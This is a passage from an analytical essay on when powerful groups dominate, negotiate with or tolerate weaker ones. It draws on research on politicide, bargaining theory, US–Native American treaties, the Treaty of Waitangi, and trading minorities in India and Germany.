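Political killing shows something similar on a much larger scale. In the late 1980s, Sri Lanka's Sinhalese-dominated government faced an uprising by the JVP, a Marxist movement that was also Sinhalese. In 1989 the government let the military act as it chose, and death squads targeted young Sinhalese men in the poor rural areas that supported the movement. Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, estimates that 13,000 to 30,000 people died in about four months.

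### Where beliefs made a difference

The Sri Lankan government and the JVP disagreed violently about how to run the country. Measures of ancestry or language miss disagreements like this, which have often led strong states to intervene in weaker ones.

In *The Clash of Ideas in World Politics*, the political scientist John Owen counted the times since 1510 that a state used force to change or preserve another country's ideology and institutions. Haas (2012), in *Review Essay on The Clash of Ideas in World Politics*, puts the total at more than 200. These states included Catholic and Protestant powers, monarchies, liberal democracies, and fascist and communist regimes. Owen says in *The Ideas-Power Nexus* that their governments acted from interest as well as conviction, because suppressing a rival ideology next door could make a government safer at home and extend its influence over the neighbour.

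That is strong evidence that ideology affects what powerful states use force for, but weaker evidence that ideological difference makes them use force more often. Owen's total, like a list of conquests, omits the times a strong state left an ideological rival alone. And in some of the 200 cases, the intervening state was trying to preserve a regime on its own side.

The timing of the interventions is more informative than their total. They cluster in three periods, from 1520 to 1650, from 1770 to 1850 and from 1917 onwards, but states with different ideologies also lived side by side between those periods. Owen argues that difference becomes dangerous when elites across several countries disagree over which system is best and their own regimes are vulnerable, either already or because of a major war. A republic today has nothing to fear from the example of a monarchy, so republicans treat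 foreign monarchists as harmless.

Haas thinks that this understates how much ideology matters, because the side losing the ideological argument stays frightened even when the winner has relaxed. He points out that the Russian tsars long resisted an alliance with republican France, although they had strong military reasons to want one. He also argues that shared conservative principles helped to keep Germany from attacking Russia in 1905, when defeat by Japan had left Russia badly weakened. That case is the kind of evidence that would support the values claim, because Germany had a large opening and similar values to Russia's, and it didn't attack. But it is only one case, and the two monarchies went to war nine years later. Haas concedes that considerations of power can override ideology, and he regrets that Owen doesn't say how strong they must be to do so.

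Harff's study comes closer to a controlled comparison. She asked why some civil wars and collapses of government lead to mass murder when most don't. She counted both genocide, in which the killers choose victims mainly by communal identity, and politicide, in which they choose them mainly as political opponents. She examined 126 episodes of internal war or regime collapse that began between 1955 and 1997. Mass murder followed in 35, and the other 91 served as controls. She measured conditions in each country one year before the killing began.

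One of those conditions was an exclusionary ideology, which she defines as a belief system with an overriding purpose that justifies restricting, persecuting or eliminating certain categories of people. Countries whose rulers held one had about 2.5 times the odds of mass murder, and autocracies had about 3.5 times the odds. Together, these two factors give a real version of the two-by-two table. The percentages are the chances of mass murder in a country that is already in a civil war or regime collapse but has none of the other risk factors in her model.

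| | No exclusionary ideology | Exclusionary ideology |
|---|---|---|
| Full or partial democracy | 2.8% | 6.9% |
| Autocracy | 9.0% | about 20% |

The last figure is calculated from Harff's coefficients, assuming that ideology multiplies the odds by the same amount under either kind of government. The rows compare rulers who face checks at home with rulers who mostly don't, which isn't a measure of relative strength. With that caveat, the table fits the values claim's prediction, since ideology adds about 4 percentage points when rulers face checks and about 11 when they mostly don't. Holding the type of government fixed matters because exclusionary ideologies were twice as common among autocracies.

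The estimate is uncertain. If ideology made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7 times in 100, which is above the usual cutoff of 5 in 100. When Harff used other measures of ethnic division, the effect of ideology shrank slightly and that figure rose to 10 or 11 in 100.

She coded ideology by type of doctrine, which reduces the risk of a circular definition, since a government that persecutes people will usually have a doctrine that permits it. Her category included strict Marxist-Leninist governments, governments based on Islamic law, rigid anticommunists, believers in ethnic superiority, and secular nationalists who barred religious movements from politics. It also included East Germany, and Taiwan until the 1980s, though neither committed mass murder in the period. A second team repeated the coding. The category is broad enough that the 2.5 could combine a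 much larger effect for a few murderous doctrines with no effect for the rest.

Harff also tested ethnic diversity, and it had no effect on the risk. Twelve of the 37 campaigns on her full list are politicides with no mention of communal victims. In Argentina, in Chile, and in China during the Cultural Revolution, killers and victims often had the same ancestors and spoke the same language. Exclusionary ideologies can target class enemies as easily as foreigners. Harff quotes the sociologist Helen Fein, who describes such ideologies as myths that place the victims "outside the sanctioned universe of obligation."

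Other researchers have questioned parts of the model. Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned?*, re-examined it once more than ten years of new data were available, and found that it gave no usable forecast without adjustments. Harff had also found that a ruling elite drawn from an ethnic minority raised the odds by a factor of about 2.5. *Recoding and Reassessing the Ethnicity of Elites* (2015) argues that a simple comparison of the two variables doesn't support this. *State-Sponsored Mass Murder* finds that involvement in a civil war is the most consistent predictor of when such killing starts, and that it matters more than how concentrated power is. This finding is less relevant to Harff's result for ideology, because every country in her comparison was already in a civil war or some other collapse.

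*Why Genocide Occurs* (2016) used a different method, looking for combinations of conditions that are enough to produce genocide. Across 139 cases with and without genocide, it found that the combination was an autocracy in which the elite's ethnicity was an active political issue, plus either an exclusionary ideology or political upheaval. Ideology is again a factor, but upheaval can take its place.

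### Which came first

People who live off the forced labour of others have a motive to believe that those others deserve their treatment. If hostile beliefs and domination occur together, the domination may have produced the beliefs.

Historians of Atlantic slavery have argued for decades about whether perceived differences between peoples helped cause it. On one account, planters wanted workers they could hold by force, bought them where they could get them, and later developed doctrines of racial inferiority to defend a system that was already profitable. Other historians reply that profit alone doesn't explain who was enslaved, because planters could have enslaved poor Europeans but didn't. On this view, religious or ethnic distinctions already determined who could be enslaved, even if the full racial theory came later.

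The two accounts disagree about what would have happened without the beliefs. If the doctrine was only an excuse, removing it would have saved nobody, because the planters would have found another. If the victims were already considered outsiders before the doctrine arose, a wider sense of who belonged would have protected people. Both accounts could be partly right if the planters chose people who were already considered outsiders, and a new doctrine made that exclusion more rigid once there was money to defend.

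Patterson's evidence on medieval Europe partly supports both sides. The Church defended slavery as a consequence of sin and part of human law, which looks like a doctrine fitted to an institution that already existed. The Church also banned selling Christians to Jews and Muslims. This was a real religious boundary, but a weaker one than the reply requires, because Christians could still own other Christians.

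In Harff's data, the ideology comes first in some cases but not in others. She describes one kind of mass murder in which a new elite takes power with a vision of a purified society, then turns on the people who have no place in it. The Khmer Rouge's killing of the Cham, a Muslim minority that posed no obvious threat to them, is hard to explain without that ideology. In the other kind, a government in a long civil war sets out to destroy the population that supports its enemy, and wanting to win is enough of a motive. Measuring ideology a year before the killing rules out excuses that rulers invented afterwards, but not beliefs that grew during a decade of fighting, and Harff did find more past upheaval in countries whose rulers held exclusionary ideologies.

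Measures of ancestry have a similar problem, because conquest moves people around. The largest ethnic group in Australia today has English ancestors, so present-day data make Australia and Britain look closely related, even though the people who lived in Australia in 1500 were genetically very distant from the English. Spolaore and Wacziarg therefore used genetic distances between the populations of 1500 to predict modern ones, since no war after 1816 could have changed who lived where in 1500. The estimated effect of relatedness on conflict rose from 24% to 37%. It would have fallen if reverse causation had been inflating it, so they attributed the increase to more accurate matching of peoples to countries.

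### Rival claims and people who don't count

Cultural difference alone is a poor explanation. Related countries fight more than unrelated ones, ethnic diversity doesn't predict mass murder, and men have dominated women who shared nearly everything with them. If cultural difference has a simple effect, the effect is too weak or too dependent on circumstances for these studies to find.

Rival claims predict conflict much better, and they help explain why distance can seem to make conflict more likely in some cases and less likely in others. Spolaore and Wacziarg distinguish goods that only one side can have from public goods, which everyone under one government has to share. Their example of a public good is a television in a shared room. Two people can watch it at once, but they may fight over the remote control, and unlike with the first kind of good, they are more likely to quarrel if their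 tastes differ. Disputes over the language of schools or the site of the capital are of this kind. They cite a study by Esteban, Mayoral and Ray, who found that deeper linguistic division within a country went with more civil conflict when the fight was mostly over public goods. Fearon and Laitin, who studied civil wars in general, did not find ethnic diversity to be a major cause.

This suggests that difference could make a weak people less attractive to conquer and harder to live with once conquered. *War and Relatedness* (Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2016), the published version of the study, adds the first half of that argument, which is that rulers have more reason to conquer people like their own because such subjects will want similar laws and policies. A ruler who conquers a very different people has to let them live by other rules or force them to change. Nobody has yet tested both halves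 of the argument together on pairs of peoples with a fixed gap in power.

The belief that the other group doesn't count is the difference in values with the best evidence of adding to the danger of unequal power, though a fair reader could still doubt it. Harff's figure of 2.5 is a moderate effect with a wide margin of error, and it applies only to mass murder during civil wars and collapses, a small and extreme part of domination. The belief does fit cases that distance can't explain, such as the murder of neighbours as class enemies. It may be more dangerous when combined with a rival claim than alone, since a group that gives its neighbours no moral weight still needs a reason to harm them.

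The claim about values therefore holds only in a narrower form. Knowing that a strong group and a weak one have different gods, languages or tastes is little help in predicting what the strong one will do. It is more useful to know whether both want something that only one can have, and whether the strong group believes it owes the weak one anything.

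## Testing what happens when relative power shifts

Any two pairs of peoples differ in more than power and values, so comparing one pair with another always leaves some doubt about what caused the difference in treatment. Following a single pair over time removes some of that doubt, because languages, religions and ideas about property usually change slowly, while one side can become much more powerful than the other within a lifetime. If the stronger side treats the weaker one worse as the power gap widens, the difference in values can't be the whole explanation, because it was there from the start.

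Many people would expect a widening gap to bring more war. The standard theory of bargaining between states implies something else.

### Peace on worse terms

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational states ever fight. War destroys things that both sides value, so if both can see roughly how it would end, they should be able to agree on something close to that result beforehand and avoid the destruction. Fearon's states can divide a disputed prize, whereas a state in Spolaore and Wacziarg's model could only fight for it or let it go.

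Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. If they go to war, A wins the whole prize with probability *p*, and otherwise B does. War also causes losses of *a* for A and *b* for B, whoever wins. A therefore expects 100*p* − *a* from war and prefers any larger share. B expects 100(1 − *p*) − *b*, so it prefers any deal that leaves A with less than 100*p* + *b*. Both sides prefer a deal to war if A's share falls between these two limits. The table shows the limits when war causes each side losses of 10.

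| A's chance of winning | A expects from war | B expects from war | A's share in splits that beat war for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| 70% | 60 | 20 | 60 to 80 |
| 90% | 80 | 0 | 80 to 100 |

The range moves as A grows stronger, but it stays 20 wide, which is the total damage the war would do to both sides. In this model, unequal power leaves as much room for a peaceful settlement as equal power does.

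Where the two sides settle within the range depends on who can set the terms. If A can make a final offer, B gets only what it would expect to get from fighting. That is 40 at even odds and nothing once A has a 90% chance of winning, so B can lose everything without a battle.

Values affect Fearon's model through the cost of war, which he measures relative to the stakes. A side that cares little about the prize has a high cost, and a people defending its home has a low one. If B's cost is 2 instead of 10, B expects 8 from fighting even when A has a 90% chance of winning, so A can get at most 92. Caring more about the land gets B a slightly bigger share, but better odds of winning would add far more.

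Fearon assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that leaders don't like gambling with their states, and that the sides can divide the prize. He thinks prizes are seldom indivisible by nature. Princes used to buy, sell and partition territory, and the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. When a prize can't be divided, the side that gets it can usually compensate the other.

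Fearon offers two main reasons why rational states still fight. One is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and each gains by exaggerating them. If A and B are both sure of winning, each expects 90 from war, so no split of 100 can satisfy both. A weak group may even fight a war it expects to lose, to show that it is hard to subdue. He mentions the Finns and the Chechens as possible examples.

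### Why a rising power can't promise restraint

The other reason is the commitment problem, in which a party can't make a believable promise because it will later gain by breaking it. Suppose two sides are contesting a harvest worth 100 each year for ten years. A war costs each side 100, and the winner takes all the remaining harvests. Each side has an even chance of winning this year, but from next year A's chance will be 90%.

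If A and B shared every harvest equally, each would get 500. If they fight now, each expects half of 1,000 minus the cost of 100, or 400, so both would rather share. But from the second year, B would expect 90 − 100 = −10 from a war over the nine remaining harvests. B would then accept getting nothing rather than fight, so A could take them all. The most A can do to keep the peace is to give B the whole first harvest. That makes waiting worth 100 to B, while fighting now is worth 400, so B attacks. A may sincerely promise to share, but B can't hold A to that promise once A is stronger.

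The speed of the change matters as well as its size. Suppose A's chance of winning rises by only four percentage points a year, from 50% in the first year to 86% in the tenth. A can now keep the peace by letting B have 86 from the first harvest and 8 less each year through the sixth, then 4 in the seventh year. B gets nothing in the last three years, yet it would never do better by fighting.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that large, rapid shifts in power explain several kinds of war that theorists had treated separately. One is an attack to gain the advantage of striking first. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and war costs each side 10. If A's chance of winning is more than 20 percentage points higher when A strikes first than when B does, at least one of them gains by attacking, however they agree to split the prize.

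Fearon stresses that the declining side may attack even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack later, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once it is weaker. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders worried that a stronger Russia would get its way in the Balkans whether or not it ever invaded. Russia could have promised to hold back, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made Berlin more willing to risk war, though he doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself.

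The problem is worse when what is being disputed is a source of strength. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands from Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it thought Stalin would use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Any people that sells land faces the same danger, since each sale can leave it with less food, fewer allies nearby and a stronger neighbour at the next negotiation.

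Powell also points out a limit of the simple model, in which a state that knows exactly what its rival wants always prefers to concede, however large the demand. Yet Britain grew readier to fight in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. A weak people may therefore fight even when it understands its position perfectly, and historians shouldn't assume that it misjudged the odds.

### Treaties that grew harsher

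The United States began making treaties with Native American nations when it was relatively weak, and made hundreds of them as its power grew fast. According to the Encyclopedia of the Great Plains, the colonising powers at first lacked the strength to defeat the Native Americans, so they used treaties instead. After 1812 the balance of population shifted towards the settlers, and treaties became a way to acquire land. Native sellers were poor and under pressure, and American negotiators often got their consent only by fraud or duress.

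*US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential in the 1820s* (2014) summarises Spirling's attempt to measure this change. He collected about 600 treaties and agreements from 1784 to 1911 and used text-analysis software to compare their wording numerically. He then used some typical examples from the historical literature to help place each document on a scale of harshness, according to what it required of the tribe.

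Spirling examined whether a reform in 1871 changed the terms of agreements between the United States and American Indian tribes. Before then, the president negotiated treaties and the Senate approved them. Congress ended formal treaty-making that year, after some 368 treaties had been ratified, according to *1871* in American Indian magazine. The House of Representatives gained a say in later agreements. Spirling found little sign that the reform changed the terms. They had begun to grow harsher in the 1820s, when the United States was gaining power relative to the tribes and could drive harder bargains.

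Unlike a count of wars, Spirling's scale can detect domination in peacetime. But the United States signed treaties with different nations as the frontier moved west, so the trend doesn't follow one pair of peoples throughout. The treaties' wording also doesn't show what happened afterwards, and Spirling notes that the government didn't always deliver what it had promised.

He concludes more broadly that institutions make little difference to the weaker party when the other side has overwhelming power. The 1871 reform is a narrow basis for that conclusion. It gave more influence to politicians elected by settlers but none to the tribes, and it came half a century after the terms had begun to worsen. A tribal veto, or a court able to enforce the tribes' treaties, might have made more difference.

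Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, studied the prices in these treaties and concluded that the United States government used its military superiority to pay less for land. The government was also the only lawful buyer in most cases. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, point out that American law barred both private settlers and European powers from buying, so no rival could offer a tribe more.

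In their own model, bargaining begins with violence. The settlers first choose how much force to use, which can include threats, driving away game and spreading disease through settlement. The Indigenous people decide how strongly to resist. The settlers then make an offer for the land, and a refusal means war. The settlers use violence early because it lowers the price they pay later. This result follows from the model's assumptions, so it doesn't show how often this happened, but it explains why a signed treaty that included payment is poor evidence that the sellers were willing.

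Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo also cite an account of Jamestown, in colonial Virginia, in which the settlers' economic interest led to a policy of removing the Indigenous people, and a matching ideology came afterwards. If that is right, the settlers' values changed while their power grew, and part of the harshness that Spirling measured may have come from beliefs that the growth in power had encouraged.

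### Who paid for the fighting

In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) asked when settlers would take land by force and when they would buy it. According to The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, they concluded that the choice depended on the relative costs of fighting and negotiating, so anything that lowered the cost of fighting, such as better weapons, made force more likely.

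They supported this with counts of treaties and battles. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that treaties with Native Americans far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?* dates the change slightly earlier, to about 1830.

On either date, terms worsened before fighting became the usual way of settling disputes. The treaties Spirling studied grew harsher in the 1820s, when treaties were still much more common than battles. A people could lose a great deal through a treaty, yet that loss is counted as peaceful in a ratio of battles to treaties. In the 1835 Treaty of New Echota, a small Cherokee faction signed away the nation's remaining land in the Southeast without the authority of the Cherokee government. Three years later American soldiers forced the Cherokee west, and thousands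 died.

Greater strength alone doesn't explain the later turn to war, because in Fearon's model it shifts the range of possible bargains without eliminating it. Anderson and McChesney attribute the turn to the standing army. Before the United States had a large one, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia, so they had good reason to negotiate. A regular army let them pass the cost to taxpayers. The Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, a polemic against the federal government, quotes a further argument from their article that professional soldiers form a class that personally gains from war, even when the population as a whole loses.

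This fits Fearon's model well. In the earlier case, where A has a 90% chance of winning a prize of 100, suppose the people who decide on war bear none of A's costs. A's lower limit then rises from 80 to 90, and the range of acceptable splits shrinks by half. If they also gain 10 from the fighting itself, for instance through promotion, the lower limit reaches 100, and no split is better than war for both sides.

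The timing is less convincing. *The War-Treaty Ratio* dates the standing army to the Mexican War of the 1840s, but the Independent Institute dates the change from militia to regular troops to 1865, a quarter century after battles began to outnumber treaties. The United States also had regular soldiers much earlier. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* describes how General Josiah Harmar of the United States Army evicted settlers from land that treaties guaranteed to tribes, but more settlers arrived. An army could restrain settlers as well as fight for them, so its existence alone explains little, and its size and orders probably mattered more.

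Settlers were also willing to fight at their own expense. Wooster's *Military-Indian Conflict* reports more than 1,500 battles and skirmishes involving the army by the end of the nineteenth century, and thousands more casualties in an unknown number of fights with civilian volunteers and state units. A count of battles based on army records would miss many of those fights and make the years before the army grew look more peaceful than they were.

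The frontier reached different peoples over time, and differences among them could have led to more war even if the balance of power had stayed the same. Anderson and McChesney thought that less clearly defined property rights among some western nations may have made deals harder to reach. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo suggest instead that some of those peoples were more closely tied to their land, or depended less on trade with settlers and so had less use for what the buyers offered.

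The commitment problem probably played a part too. Harmar's failure shows that the American government couldn't make its own citizens keep its promises, a version of the problem that Fearon's model leaves out because it treats each side as a single actor. By 1786 the Haudenosaunee, Cherokee, Shawnee and several other nations had responded to the broken treaties by forming an alliance, the United Indian Nations, to combine their strength while they still had a good deal of it.

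The Santee Sioux of Minnesota fought much later in their decline. According to the Independent Institute, they sold 24 million acres to the United States in 1851 for $1,410,000, or about six cents an acre, and the government failed to pay as agreed. By 1862 thousands of settlers were moving onto their land, the crops had failed and the Sioux were desperate for food. They tried to take the land back and lost within about a month. Military courts condemned 303 prisoners after trials of about ten minutes each, and the government hanged 38 of them. Giving up the land had left the Sioux with little power to make the United States pay what it owed.

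### A treaty in New Zealand and none in Australia

Britain colonised New Zealand and Australia on very different terms. In 1840 the Crown and some 540 *rangatira*, or Māori chiefs, signed the Treaty of Waitangi. No colonial government in Australia ever made a treaty with an Aboriginal people, as Deadly Story's *Treaties in Other Countries* notes. From 1788 Britain claimed Australian land as if nobody owned it, although as many as half a million people lived there.

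Power is an obvious possible explanation for the difference. Māori had been buying muskets from traders since the 1810s, built strong fortifications and outnumbered the Europeans in New Zealand by dozens to one. Aboriginal peoples fought the settlers too, but in smaller groups and mostly without firearms. Quillette's *Why Britain Signed a Treaty with the Māori but Not with Australia’s* (2025), a video based on a review of the historian Bain Attwood's work, covers early British views of the military risk in Australia. It also covers the rival explanations that Australia began as a penal colony and that Māori had a different political organisation, which may have provided leaders the British could negotiate with.

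Some writers emphasise earlier contact. Quadrant's *Why New Zealand Has a Treaty and Australia Doesn’t* argues that decades of missionary work gave Māori and the British a written language in which to make an agreement, while in Australia a large military party arrived all at once. Others point to competition for New Zealand. By 1840 private groups were trying to colonise it, and Solidarity's *Did the Treaty of Waitangi bring justice?*, a socialist account, says Britain wanted to control their settlement and shut out French claims. Rival buyers should let a weaker people ask a higher price for its land, but the treaty removed that advantage by giving the Crown the first right to buy from Māori.

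British attitudes could also have softened between 1788 and 1840. Missionaries and humanitarians had become influential, and in Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo's model, outside supporters who make resistance easier reduce violence and raise the price of land. But attitudes in London can't be the whole explanation. In 1835 John Batman, a settler, made a private treaty with Aboriginal elders near what is now Melbourne, and the governor of New South Wales declared it void. Five years later, British officials were collecting Māori chiefs' signatures on the Treaty of Waitangi in New Zealand.

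The comparison covers only two countries, which differ in at least five ways, so it can't show how much Māori strength contributed to the treaty. It does count against values as the explanation, if values mean cultural distance, because both peoples differed greatly from the British in language, religion and ideas about land, yet Britain negotiated with only one of them.

New Zealand's own history is a better test, because the two peoples stayed the same while the balance of power between them changed. By the end of the 1850s, settlers outnumbered Māori. In SBS's *What Australia can learn from New Zealand about signing a treaty with its Indigenous peoples*, the historian Michael Belgrave says the British government clearly accepted in 1840 that it had major obligations to Māori. Before the decade was over, he says, it would guarantee their rights only as long as they didn't interfere with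 settlers' needs.

The British position therefore began to weaken while Māori were still the large majority, earlier than population numbers alone would suggest. Settlers' demand for land was already rising, so the rival claim may have mattered before the change in power was complete. The harshest measures came later. In 1863 British and colonial troops invaded the Waikato, the heartland of the Māori King movement, which had united tribes opposed to selling more land. That year the colonial parliament let the government confiscate land from tribes the government considered rebellious. The government took more than three million acres, some from people who hadn't fought, and later returned or paid for part of the land.

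Anderson and McChesney's argument about who pays fits these wars better than Fearon's, since Britain supplied most of the troops and bore much of the expense, while the colonists stood to gain the land. Fearon's account of a declining side that attacks early doesn't fit, because the King movement was keeping the source of its bargaining power by refusing to sell land, and the stronger side invaded.

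Britain then began to withdraw its regiments, which left the colonists to pay for any further fighting. In 1867, before the conflict had ended, their parliament created four Māori seats and let Māori men vote for them without owning property individually. Most had been unable to vote before because their tribes held land in common. The cost of more war may have encouraged this concession, but some politicians also wanted to reward the tribes that had sided with the government and draw Māori into colonial institutions. The colonists gave up little power, since the four members sat in a house of more than seventy and could not have reversed the confiscations by themselves.

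## Finding what has restrained stronger groups

New Zealand's colonists made concessions to Māori only after taking much of their land. Other strong groups have held back much sooner and lived for centuries beside people they could have robbed or driven out. Their reasons for holding back affect whether the peace would last if they grew even stronger.

### Work that nobody else could do

In 1026 the Afghan ruler Mahmud of Ghazni sacked Somnath, a Hindu pilgrimage centre on the west coast of India, and killed many of its people. Yet in 1262 the authorities of the rebuilt temple granted a large area of its land to a Muslim trader from Hormuz, in the Persian Gulf, so that he would settle in the nearby port. They knew that a colony of Muslim merchants would bring trade and taxes.

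In *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, Jha (2013) explains this kind of tolerance with a model of a town of locals and outsiders. Anyone can work, attack someone or leave, but outsiders can leave more easily because they have contacts elsewhere. If the two groups sell the same goods, a strong local who attacks a weak outsider takes the outsider's property and may also get rid of a competitor. If the outsiders sell something that locals need and can't make, driving them out makes it scarce and expensive.

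Being useful isn't enough to protect outsiders, because locals can seize land or machines and, over time, learn most crafts. If a few outsiders earn very high profits, robbing them once may also look better than trading with them for years, especially in a crisis. Jha therefore expects lasting peace only where locals can neither steal nor copy what makes the outsiders useful, and where locals share in the profit.

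Muslim merchants in India's ports met both conditions from about the eighth century to the seventeenth. The pilgrimage to Mecca supported the largest textile market in the world, and only Muslims could trade there. Hindus couldn't steal the merchants' network of contacts, and building a rival one would have cost far too much. On land, Hindus could split a long trade route into short stages and take over each one, but they couldn't do this with an ocean crossing. Any Muslim could join the trade, including a new convert, so competition limited what the merchants could charge.

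The effects seem to have outlasted the trade. European ships had ended the Muslims' advantage by about 1700, but Jha found that only about 10% of the medieval ports had a Hindu-Muslim riot between 1850 and 1950, compared with about 40% of other towns. The ports were poorer and more religiously mixed, conditions that researchers usually associate with more violence.

Much of the gap in that comparison may come from something else about the coast. Jha also identified 53 towns that had natural harbours but never became medieval ports, and only 17% of those had a riot. Riots in obscure towns, including many of the old ports, may also have gone unrecorded, which would make the ports look more peaceful than they were. Jha's main estimates use the 248 towns with complete data and adjust for geography and medieval history. In those estimates, a port was still about 25 percentage points less likely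 to have had a riot. Current trade doesn't explain the result, because ports whose harbours had since silted up were as peaceful as the rest, and modern ports were not unusually peaceful.

Surat and Ahmadabad, less than 140 miles apart, illustrate the difference. Muslims make up about an eighth of the population in each. Surat was a great medieval port. Ahmadabad was a capital founded by Muslim rulers, where Hindu and Muslim craftsmen competed for the court's business and lived in separate walled quarters whose gates they barred at night. During the Gujarat riots of 2002, Ahmadabad had 24 days of violence that killed more than 324 people. Surat had a reputation as an "oasis of peace".

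Jha attributes the persistence to habits and organisations that grew up around the trade. Muslim communities in the ports specialised in work that Hindus tended to avoid, formed joint ventures with Hindus, and paid for clinics and water projects that everyone could use. In a 2005 survey, Muslims in districts with medieval ports owned about as much as their non-Muslim neighbours, while Muslims in other towns owned less.

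Trading minorities elsewhere have fared worse. Chinese traders in Indonesia and South Asian traders in East Africa were useful too, but they relied on closed family networks, so a small group kept much of the profit. Some paid rulers for protection. Jha points out that this gave rulers a reason to permit an occasional pogrom, to remind the minority that it needed their protection. In Spain, the Crown had depended on educated Jews as administrators. Once enough of them had converted to Christianity, the converts could do the work, and in 1492 Spain expelled the Jews who had not converted.

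### When the lenders became replaceable

German history offers a better test, because the Protestant Reformation, which began in 1517, made Jewish moneylenders easier to replace in some cities but not in others. Becker and Pascali (2018), in *Religion, Division of Labor and Conflict*, studied these moneylenders before and after the Reformation began. The Catholic Church forbade Christians to lend at interest but tolerated Jewish lending at moderate rates. Jews were also more literate than their neighbours, and guilds kept them out of many other trades, so lending became their main occupation.

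Protestant authorities allowed or at least tolerated Christians lending at interest, while the Catholic Church reaffirmed its ban. If being hard to replace had protected Jews, they should have become less safe in Protestant cities than in Catholic ones, especially where they had been lenders.

Becker and Pascali tested this on 1,298 cities from 1300 to 1700, recording whether each city killed or expelled Jews in each century. On average, 13% of cities did so per century. After the Reformation, the rate rose by 5.2 percentage points in Protestant cities relative to Catholic ones. Nearly all of this shift came from cities where Jews had been moneylenders before 1500. Among those cities, the difference was largest where the economy depended mainly on trade. The rate there rose from about 30% to 40% in cities that became Protestant and fell from about 40% to 10% in cities that stayed Catholic.

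An obvious rival explanation is the preaching of Martin Luther, who late in life urged rulers to burn synagogues and expel the Jews. Calvin wrote much less against Jews and was more willing to accept lending at interest, so the shift should be larger in Lutheran territories if preaching caused it and in Calvinist territories if competition did. Becker and Pascali found the larger shift in Calvinist territories. The test is imperfect because they classified cities by the ruler's faith, and the subjects of a Calvinist ruler often remained Lutheran.

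They also lack records of who lent money in the decades after the Reformation. Their evidence that Christians took over moneylending comes from narrative history and from a Prussian census of 1882, in which Jews had a smaller share of banking in Protestant areas. The sudden change in where persecution occurred still fits competition better than the other explanations they tried, such as schooling, war and city size.

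German rulers could have killed or expelled the Jews of these cities as easily in 1450 as in 1550, but by 1550 the majority had less to lose by doing so. A minority that depends on its usefulness for protection can therefore become much less safe even if neither side's armed strength changes. A ruler who acquires a larger army also has no more reason than before to attack people whose work he still can't replace.

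Usefulness had not made Jews fully safe either. Mobs and city governments killed Jews across Germany during the Black Death, when Jews were still the main lenders. Rulers charged Jews special taxes for protection, and some expelled them and then invited them back a few years later.

### Leaving people something to tax

A ruler can also need what a people produces without needing any particular skill of theirs. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) compares two kinds of bandit. A roving bandit takes everything, since the next bandit would take whatever he left, and his victims soon stop producing more than they can hide. A stationary bandit stays in one territory, keeps other thieves out and takes a regular share as tax. His income depends on the whole territory's output, so he has what Olson calls an encompassing interest in the territory.

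Suppose a territory would produce 100 sacks of grain a year if nobody taxed it, and each percentage point of tax reduces the harvest by one sack because people work less.

| Tax rate | Harvest | Ruler's revenue | Left for the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ruler collects the most at a 50% tax, because above that rate the harvest shrinks faster than his share grows. He also gains by making the territory richer. If spending 5 sacks on guards and roads raises the harvest by half, his revenue at that rate rises from 25 sacks to 37.5, so he spends the 5 sacks.

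Olson argues that majorities who govern themselves will tax at a still lower rate, as Dourado explains in *An Olsonian puzzle*. In the example, a ruling group that also earns a fifth of the territory's income does best with a rate of 37.5%, because it loses some of its own earnings when the tax discourages work. If it earns half the income, it does best by taking nothing from the others.

As evidence, Olson describes Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who lived off the people in his territory but suppressed other thieves. Most of those people apparently preferred him to the roving bandits. The case illustrates Olson's argument but doesn't test it, and being preferable to bandits is a low standard. An encompassing interest discourages plunder, but the ruler still dominates. At the 50% tax, the people keep 25 sacks out of a possible 100 and have no say in the arrangement.

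The restraint can get stronger as the ruler does, because a ruler whom nobody can overthrow expects to collect taxes for longer. It fails when he expects to lose power soon. Suppose a herd of cattle is worth 100 and brings in 10 a year in tax. A ruler who expects to last twenty years leaves the herd alone because he will collect 200 in tax. One who expects to last five years would collect only 50, so he seizes the herd. Olson adds that succession is inherently uncertain in a dictatorship, and concludes that autocracies rarely perform well economically for more than a generation.

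A ruler's secure hold on power doesn't protect subjects if the ruler wants something other than revenue. In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that Olson treats the stationary bandit as roughly a profit-maximiser, and names Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Stalin's government took grain from starving regions in 1932 and 1933, and Mao's Great Leap Forward led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people. Both men held power firmly and had a financial reason to keep peasants alive and working.

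A ruler may also want what the land produces without needing the people who live on it. The United States lost little revenue by removing the Cherokee from the Southeast, because settlers and the people they enslaved could farm the same fields. An encompassing interest protects people only while their labour is hard to replace, the same weakness that exposed the Jewish lenders.

### Goods that do not exist yet

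*What prevents Hindu-Muslim conflict*, a Rocking Our Priors podcast page about Jha's work, lists another condition for peace, which is that the more vulnerable group must be able to credibly threaten to leave or stop producing. Such a threat can work even against people with no lasting stake in the place.

*Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007) describes a case from late precolonial west central Africa, where middlemen travelled inland to obtain goods such as ivory, wax and rubber. The middlemen were stronger than the producers, there was no government to intervene, and stealing was often cheaper than buying.

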